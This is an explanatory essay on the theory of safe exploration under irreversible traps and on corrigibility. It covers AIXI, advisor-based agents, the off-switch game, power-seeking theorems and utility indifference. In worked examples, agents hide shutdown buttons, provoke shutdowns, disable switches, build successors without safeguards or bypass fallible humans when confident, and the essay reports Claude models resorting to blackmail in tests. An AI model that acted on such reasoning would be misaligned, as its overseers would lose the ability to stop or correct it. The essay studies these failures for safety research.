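Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, left or right, on the first of T steps. In one world, pressing left gives a reward of 1 on every step and pressing right gives 0. In the other world, the effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it presses a button, and no later action changes the reward.

If the agent presses left with probability *p*, its regret is (1 − *p*)T in the first world and *p*T in the second. The average over the pair is

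½(1 − *p*)T + ½*p*T = T/2.

This does not depend on *p*, so no policy does better than any other. Over 1,000 steps, every policy loses 500 on average, and at least 500 in one of the two worlds. After one step the agent knows which world it is in, but by then it can't use the information.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when traps are possible. Regret is sublinear if the regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows, which is the usual test of whether an agent learns. An agent that could switch buttons at any time would have sublinear regret, because it would lose at most one step's reward.

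### How ordinary guarantees leave out traps

Most theorems about regret assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some, including those of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi, assume that it can reach every state from every other state. Others assume that somebody resets the environment after each attempt, as when a video game restarts.

A less obvious method is to redefine regret. Some definitions compare the agent with the best policy starting from its current situation. Under these definitions, an agent that has pressed the wrong button has no regret on any later step, because every action earns 0. Plaut and colleagues point out that these definitions count an agent in Hell as a success.

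Algorithms designed under these assumptions can be dangerous where traps exist. Kosoy notes that many of them explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent picks one of ten actions at random on 1% of its steps, and one of the ten is fatal. The chance of a fatal action is 0.001 per step, so the chance of surviving 5,000 steps is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A developer can accept that risk in a simulator, but not when the agent is performing surgery or controlling a spaceship.

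### AIXI

Perhaps a cleverer agent could avoid traps by reasoning about them in advance. The standard model of an ideally clever agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It extends Solomonoff's predictor to environments that respond to actions. Let each observation *o* include the reward *r* for that step. AIXI's forecast is a mixture of all computable environments ν, weighted by the universal prior:

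ξ(*o*₁…*o*ₜ | do(*a*₁…*a*ₜ)) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(*o*₁…*o*ₜ | do(*a*₁…*a*ₜ)), summed over all ν.

After a history *h*, AIXI takes the action *a* that has the highest value of

max over π of (1 − γ) · E[ *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … | *h*, do(*a*), π ].

Here π is the policy that AIXI would follow after *a*, and the expectation uses ξ in place of the unknown true environment. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

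Hutter proved that AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, learns to predict with a small total error, in its case the results of its own actions. But it might not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it can keep choosing actions that earn less reward than others would.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how a simplified version of AIXI stops exploring. One action always pays ½. The other pays 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that this step never comes and ¼ that it has already come. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at once is worth

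0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59,

which beats the 0.5 from playing safe. But suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries again, even if the action starts to pay at step 101.

### A prior that experience cannot correct

In that example, the agent makes a reasonable bet. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI can also behave absurdly if its prior is bad enough. The construction starts with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. An environment ν behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The "dogmatic" prior gives ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small ε.

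While the agent follows π, the two components make the same forecasts, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.05, the probability the agent assigns to ν stays at 1 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.95. The agent therefore expects to earn at most 0.05 by departing from π, and it keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than that.

Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, and π gets one bit in three right. AIXI with this prior also gets one in three right forever, although tossing a coin would get half right.

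AIXI's definition allows this prior because it still gives some weight to every computable environment. A bad choice of universal computer is a much smaller problem for Solomonoff's predictor, which makes only a limited number of additional errors before the data correct it. AIXI never gets the data that would correct it, because it never takes the actions that would produce them.

AIXI's other optimality properties offer little reassurance. It is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for each one some environment rewards its choices and punishes all others. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages value over all environments, but only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. One solid result is that AIXI's policy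 converges on the best one in environments without traps, if the agent can always get back to every state and looks further and further ahead.

### Why guaranteed success requires trying everything

Designers can fix under-exploration by making the agent explore more. The usual target is asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, it requires that in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value achievable *from its current position* shrinks to zero. This standard is much easier to meet than sublinear regret because an agent in a trap can still meet it.

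Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality is a disastrous standard in dangerous environments. They assume that no course of action in the true environment permanently secures near-maximal reward. Under this assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable sequence of actions infinitely often in every recurring situation that a program can recognise.

Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions ten times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward of 1 forever after the eleventh try. The agent would never get that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try the sequence an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on.

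If each try of one of these sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and with endless tries it falls to zero. The agent can avoid this only if its destruction becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world that can no longer do anything fatal has probably also lost most of its useful abilities.

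A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing out. They consider AIXI's reluctance to explore reasonable for the same reason. But the safety of such an agent depends entirely on its prior, which may assign too little probability to a danger as easily as too much.

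The missing information must come from outside the agent. People can supply it in advance, for example by listing the dangerous actions or providing a policy known to be safe. A language model's training text supplies some of this information, such as the many warnings about deleting databases. But Kosoy points out that much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which is a reason to let the agent ask for help while it acts.

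### Delegating to an advisor

In the mirror-image worlds, a mentor who knows what the buttons do reduces the regret from T/2 to 0 by pressing a button once. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning extends this idea to a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states and actions. At any step, the agent can let an advisor act and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

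The agent uses Thompson sampling to pick a hypothesis about its environment and follows the best policy for it. Each hypothesis also specifies which actions the advisor might take. Before acting, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under *every* hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

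In the mirror-image worlds, an agent that picks the first hypothesis would press left on its own. Under the second hypothesis the advisor would never press left, so the agent delegates. The advisor's press then reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent never has to delegate again.

Kosoy proves that, ignoring constant factors, regret is at most (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the agent delegates to the advisor about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. With γ = 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, its regret is at most 1,000, and it delegates about 10 times. With γ = 0.99999999, it looks about 100 million steps ahead, and the regret bound rises to 1 million and the number of delegations to about 100. The bound on the share of reward lost therefore falls from 10% to 1%. The agent can end up performing far better than an advisor who rarely takes the best action.

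However, the regret bound has large constant factors. It grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so with thousands of hypotheses it is informative only for extremely long runs. The agent also discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one.

Plaut and colleagues remove the limit on the number of states. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of queries both grow sublinearly with the number of steps, *T*. But regret grows as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, again leaving out constants, regret is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten.

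### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a mentor with an AIXI-like agent that considers every computable environment. The agent is pessimistic because its prior includes environments where rewards can be as low as −L, for some large number L, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new, but its beliefs still allow for a large loss.

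At each step *t*, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the highest value it can expect under its prior. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
2. With probability *t*^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes control for ln *t* ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither trigger hands control to a mentor, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

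Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to an environment that will pay −L from now on. Since it can get at most 1 otherwise, its value is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p*L = 1 − (L + 1)*p*.

With L = 99, a probability of 0.02 lowers the value to −1, so a mentor takes control. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the same probability would lower the value by only 0.02.

This agent still maximises an ordinary expected value, and only the range of rewards has changed. That makes it simpler than Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst plausible hypothesis.

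### How well the agent performs

The random trigger lets the agent learn what its mentors can achieve. At step 1,000 a mentor takes over with probability 0.1, and at step 1,000,000 with probability 0.01. The mentors' periods of control get longer, so their share of the work falls slowly. With γ = 0.9, the bound on this share is 35% over the first million steps and 5% over the first billion.

The safety trigger fires only a limited number of times, however long the agent runs. If the true environment has prior weight *w*, the expected number of firings is at most L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*). For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, L = 99 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 690,000 steps.

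Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret against its best mentor as of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε > 0. More exactly, they prove that the *squares* of the gaps at each step between the best mentor's value and the agent's add up to at most about T^(2/3) ln T. The gaps themselves therefore add up to at most about T^(5/6), which is still sublinear. The number of steps with a gap of at least ε is of smaller order than T^(2/3 + ε).

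Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 1% of T, and over a billion it is 0.1%, but the constants again matter. With one mentor and the figures above, a single term of the bound exceeds T until T is about 10²², so no real agent would run long enough to confirm the trend the theorem describes.

The theorem also measures each gap from the agent's current situation. If the agent fell into a trap where every policy earns 0, the gap would also be 0. The performance guarantee therefore does not rule out traps, and the agent's safety depends on a separate theorem.

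### Stopping complexity and the safety theorem

The safety theorem uses a measure of how novel a moment is, called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history one symbol at a time and halts at exactly that moment.

The moment an agent first deletes a storage volume has low stopping complexity, because "halt at the first deletion" is a short program. An uneventful moment late in a run usually has higher stopping complexity, because the program may have to specify the step number *t*, which takes about log₂ *t* bits. The thousandth deletion is less novel than the first, because the program has to count to a thousand.

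For each such program, the agent's prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the program halts and then gives a reward of −L forever. Past experience provides no evidence against this environment, because its predictions have so far matched those of the normal one. Environments with shorter programs have more weight. When the agent reaches a novel moment, these environments have enough weight to lower its value to −1, and a mentor takes over. The agent can also foresee when its next action would produce such a moment, so it never chooses that action.

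Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the optimising policy never causes an event E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that does not depend on the event. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L must be at least about a million, and each extra bit doubles that minimum. The drawback of raising L is that the bound on how often the safety trigger fires rises in proportion. For the environment above, the bound rises from 690,000 steps to about 7 billion.

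The agent avoids unfamiliar actions because they might lead to a Hell, even though it has no evidence that one exists. The dogmatic prior kept AIXI following a foolish policy in the same way. Here the agent keeps to familiar behaviour, but a mentor can lead it to try something new.

### What "simple" leaves out

The theorem covers only events that a short program can recognise from the agent's actions and observations, such as the agent deleting a storage volume. It may not cover the agent harming a customer, because a program that recognises harm could be very long, and some harm never appears in the agent's observations.

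An event also has to be unprecedented. If PocketOS's engineers had served as mentors and never deleted storage, an agent with a large enough L would not have made its deletion request. But if they had routinely deleted old volumes, deletion would not have been unprecedented. The event to prevent would then have been deleting a volume that somebody still needed, which takes more bits to describe.

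When the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would take here" is a simple event, so a large enough L rules out all such actions. This stronger guarantee cannot be obtained for human mentors, because they have no short description.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limitations:

- No computer can run the agent exactly, and even a version that guards only against quickly recognisable events would be very slow.
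- The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it.
- The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created.
- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop it.

The successor problem is especially hard because an agent could build a successor through steps that each look familiar. The theorem would help only if some short program recognised the whole sequence.

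The methods that ask for help differ most in what they promise about traps:

| Method | Environments | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list, each with finitely many states | The best policy from the start |
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with similar states alike | The mentor from the start |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Every computable environment | The best mentor from the agent's current situation |

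A comparison that begins at the start includes all the loss from falling into a trap. Kosoy, and Plaut and colleagues, can make this comparison because they assume more about the environment. Ebtekar and Cohen assume far less, so they protect only against simple unprecedented events.

### Measuring catastrophe against a baseline

Regret also doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve a value of 100 and a real one achieves 50, so its regret is 50. The regret is the same whether people would have achieved 40 without any agent, in which case the agent has helped them, or 90, in which case it has done serious damage.

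Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace the best possible agent with two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution over events that has the shortest description and is independent of those preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree *c*, between 0 and 1, if

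V ≤ *c*V⊥ + (1 − *c*)V₀.

In the worked example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one place that people seek and another that they avoid. People have already moved the state close to the place they seek and continue to improve it, which gives a baseline value of about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half the benefit, so *c* = 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase and lowers the value to 7.7 has a *c* of about 0.01.

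Their other example is a city that a player has built in Minecraft. Setting every block in the world to a random value would destroy the city. This would be a catastrophe, though still much better than what a malicious agent could build, such as a city of giant spiders for a player with a phobia of them. Marklund and colleagues chose the random world as their reference point because the usual worry about AI is indifference to what people want, and they think the worst possible outcome misrepresents that worry.

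The definition applies to expected value, which hides rare disasters. In the grid example, an agent that achieves 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 9. This is above the baseline of 7.8, so its performance is not catastrophic to any degree, even though it has a one in ten chance of achieving nothing. Anyone using the definition to judge safety would also need to look at the spread of outcomes.

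Marklund and colleagues compare their no-agent baseline with one that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the performance of an agent that always delegates to a person. Kosoy's baseline fits the methods above more closely, since they try to guarantee that the agent matches a mentor. It is lower than the no-agent baseline if the mentors are worse at the task than the people they replace. An agent could then match its mentors and still leave people worse off than they would be without it.

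### Do these results apply to trained networks?

AIXI is incomputable, and today's agents are neural networks that nobody designed to calculate an expected value over all computable environments. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* acknowledges that reinforcement learning produces a policy whose planning, if any, is hidden. AIXI pursues reward by definition, while a trained network might pursue something else. The definition of AIXI also assumes that the agent is separate from the world it acts on.

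The essay replies that idealised models can still be useful, and that a pretrained network is quite close to the black-box predictor at the centre of AIXI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), goes further and describes universal AI as a "theoretically well understood" endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter co-wrote the report. But AIXI's behaviour depends so much on its prior that knowing its definition leaves much open about how such a system would act.

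*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) weakens the objection about hidden planning. Its agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment and does not plan. Like many practical learning systems, it predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes arbitrarily close to asymptotic optimality if its set of candidate predictors includes the true one. But AIQI also takes random actions at a fixed rate, so, like the agent with ten actions, it will eventually take a fatal action if one is always available.

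The negative results transfer to trained networks more easily than the positive ones. The T/2 calculation holds for any policy, including a network's, so a network with no prior information about the buttons and nobody to ask has the same odds as AIXI.

The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, by contrast, depends on a prior that gives meaningful weight to every simple way things could go wrong. Trained networks are not guaranteed to do this, and can make confident predictions in situations unlike any in their training. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that networks resemble Solomonoff's predictor closely enough for engineers to adapt the method, and *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests approximating this kind of pessimism with systems that detect unfamiliar inputs. Ebtekar and Cohen offer no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether a network trained this way would hand over control at the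 right moments, or how much useful work it would still do.

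## Keeping an acting system open to correction

An agent that asks a mentor for help decides when to hand over control. Its operators may also need to take control without being asked, either because the agent is doing something wrong or because they have changed their minds. An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to let its operators stop, correct or change it.

### What corrigibility requires

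Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea. On their definition, a corrigible agent does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

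Corrigibility is different from obedience. An agent could carry out every order it receives and still not be corrigible, because it could hide a fault so that nobody orders it to stop. A corrigible agent might refuse to delete a customer's data, as long as it does not resist when its operators respond by shutting it down.

Corrigibility also differs from having the right goal. The robot that vacuums carpets that are already clean has the wrong goal, but it is corrigible if it lets people switch it off and retrain it. An agent with exactly the right goal might resist a shutdown that it correctly judges to be a mistake. People want corrigibility because they usually cannot tell in advance whether an agent's goal is right.

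### Why most goals favour staying on

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to changes of goal, because an agent that wants coffee expects less coffee if somebody reprograms it to want tea.

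Sceptics reply that self-preservation is an animal instinct, which a machine would lack unless somebody programmed it in. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests the argument with mathematics that assumes no instincts.

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or go into a hallway that leads to three rooms. It cannot stay in the hallway, but it can stay in any room forever. It maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the place where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids shutdown. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in one case in a thousand.

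The theorem generalises this by counting the ways to rearrange any reward function's values among the states. Suppose swapping the labels of some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. Then, under a further condition that keeps the remaining outcomes separate, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown is a single outcome, so an agent that can reach several other long-run outcomes will tend to avoid it.

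Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½. The hallway has a power of ¾, because the agent can choose the best of three rooms. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. However, seeking power is not always likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's small environments, the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third.

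### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem about shutdown has several premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal.
- The agent maximises average reward over an endless run.
- Shutdown is permanent, and the agent has other places to settle.
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, each counted equally.

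The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because designers do not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. In the example, a designer could avoid the problem just by giving shutdown the highest reward, but the agent would then shut itself down at once and be of little use.

An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the agent in the example cares only about its next step, it compares shutdown with the hallway, and each has the higher reward in half of the rearrangements, so the tendency disappears. An agent that handles short, separate tasks may be closer to this case than to the endless run.

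For trained networks, the most serious problem is the assumption that the policy is optimal. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and it may produce a policy that does not aim at reward, as Turner has argued elsewhere. In that case, counting reward functions gives little evidence about which goals training will instil. The paper cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

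Language models could also acquire self-preserving behaviour more simply, from the text they are trained on. When Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. On this account, the models had picked up a familiar story about machines rather than worked out that survival would serve their goals. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. That does not refute the general argument, since a more capable agent could work out unaided that survival would serve its goals.

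### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure how good its plan is. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, meaning it proposes the plan and waits for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

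Suppose the agent thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A well-informed human would allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent defers because the human can prevent its mistake.

In general, the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

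where U is the plan's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan with that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always decides correctly. It is positive whenever the agent thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad. The agent has no reason to switch itself off either, since that would throw away the chance of a good plan.

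The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about the plan's value. If lightning switched the agent off half the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the agent would do better to switch itself off.

### When deferring stops paying

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

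This is still better than the alternatives. But if the agent is 95% sure that its plan is good, it no longer defers, because acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while deferring to the same human is worth 7.125 − 0.25, or about 6.9.

| Confidence in the plan | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 25% | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
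| 95% | 25% | 8.5 | 0 | 6.9 |

With this human, the agent defers only when its confidence is between 40% and about 86%. It switches itself off below that range and acts without deferring above it. An agent that is 95% confident defers only to a human who errs less than about 9.5% of the time, and an agent that is certain does not defer to anyone who ever errs.

A system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an agent that is confident but wrong will treat its operators like the toddler and not let them switch it off.

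People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.4 at 60% confidence and 6.8 at 95%, so the agent makes the same choices as before. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the agent's choice.

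Designers cannot solve the problem by making every agent very unsure of itself. If the plan is good with probability 0.95 but the designers make the agent believe 0.3, the agent expects to lose 1.25 by deferring to the human who errs a quarter of the time, so it switches itself off and forgoes a plan worth 8.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

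### Learning enough to stop listening

A deeper objection is that the agent's uncertainty does not last. In the game, the agent can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. At 60% confidence, an agent that could learn the plan's true value this way would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 from disabling the switch, against 2.5 from deferring to the fallible human.

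Uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction only if it covers the mistake that people need to correct. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction, but the agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists being turned off because that would stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about the goal itself, which its programmers got wrong.

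When the human and the agent in the off-switch game know different things, giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to defer to the human. Nayebi (2025) recounts this finding from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The effect arises because the human can infer something about what the agent has seen from the agent's proposal.

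### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues instead kept the agent's ordinary goal and added a reward for shutting down. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal.

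Suppose a robot has a shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it. If nobody does, the robot's job is worth 10. If somebody does, the robot shuts down and gets a fixed reward. The robot can hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or misbehave, which raises it to 90%. Either action lowers the value of the job from 10 to 9.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
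|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is 2, the robot hides the shutdown button, and if it is 20, the robot misbehaves to get itself shut down. It leaves the button alone when the reward matches what the job is worth. But that value changes as the robot works, so a reward that was right at the start could become wrong.

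Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. After a first action *a*, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*].

The adjustment makes both cases equally valuable in expectation. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, merely to change the chance of a press. The proof assumes that the programmers have a correct U_S, which is hard to write. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, for instance, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

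### How indifference fails

The agent also won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would reduce normal utility by 0.01. The agent skips this step, however low U_S is when machines keep running after a press, because *f* rises to compensate for the low value. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, but the technique does not achieve it.

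A second failure can arise when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin.

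The agent is reasoning like the driver who conditions on arriving on time and concludes that the roads are clear. It treats "nobody pressed the button" as evidence of good luck, even though its own arm created the connection between the two. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people press the button for it. Soares and colleagues think that another kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this failure. They are less hopeful about the problem with successors, because the technique depends on compensating the agent for what it loses.

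*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such an agent would not resist shutdown but, like the robot with a reward of 20, it may misbehave to get people to press the shutdown button. The paper argues that designers can overcome this problem.

### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid shutdown without any plan to do so. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for working indoors and 10 for working outdoors, but on half of its trips outside people carry it back in and it gets nothing. The average reward for going out is then 5, so a robot that learns from this average will learn to stay indoors, where people don't interrupt it.

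Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility, published in 2016, addresses this problem. It treats an interruption as something that temporarily replaces the agent's policy. Some learning methods, called off-policy methods, can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate of an action's value towards

*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

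which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the *best* next action *a*′, whatever action actually followed. With no discounting, the robot's estimate for going outdoors is 10, because being carried inside was not its best next action. It therefore keeps choosing outdoor work.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong prove that off-policy methods can learn the best policy for a given reward as if nobody had interfered, as long as interruptions are not too frequent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead ask whether the best policy lets people turn the agent off in the first place. Nayebi adds that neither interruptibility nor utility indifference ensures that an agent is honest or that its successors stay correctable.

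The result does not apply directly to language-model agents. Their reward training usually reinforces the model's own actions, so they resemble the robot that learned from the average. If developers score interrupted runs as failures, they may teach the model to avoid interruption.

### Ranked utilities

Nayebi gives safety its own terms in the agent's utility and makes them outweigh the task. The one-step version, based on the off-switch game, adds up five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

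1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, calculated from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world.
5. The task: ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

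The weights α₁ to α₅ must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With B = 20, weights of 400, 250, 200, 160 and 1 satisfy this condition, since 400 is more than 200 + 80 + 20. They also satisfy Nayebi's other conditions if every lasting side effect lowers the caution term by at least 0.5. The agent that is 95% sure of its plan would gain about 1.6 on the task by bypassing the fallible human but lose 800 on deference, so it waits, as it would at any level of confidence.

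Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this weighted sum of five utilities always waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and otherwise pursues its task. A companion result shows that no single stream of reward can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment that has an off action worth 0, a way to tamper with the reward for a much larger payoff, and disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. Since the weighted sum is also a single number, the improvement seems to come from rewarding deference directly instead of hoping that it follows from the task.

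Learned versions of the five utilities will contain errors. For the weights above, Nayebi's bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour in one step is

0.035 × (planning error + 4 × model error).

If both errors are 0.1, the bound is 1.75%. However, the model error is the largest error over every possible history, including histories unlike any in training, and nobody knows how to guarantee that this error is small for a neural network. Nayebi presents the remaining difficulty as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, which is accurate but makes it sound easier than it is.

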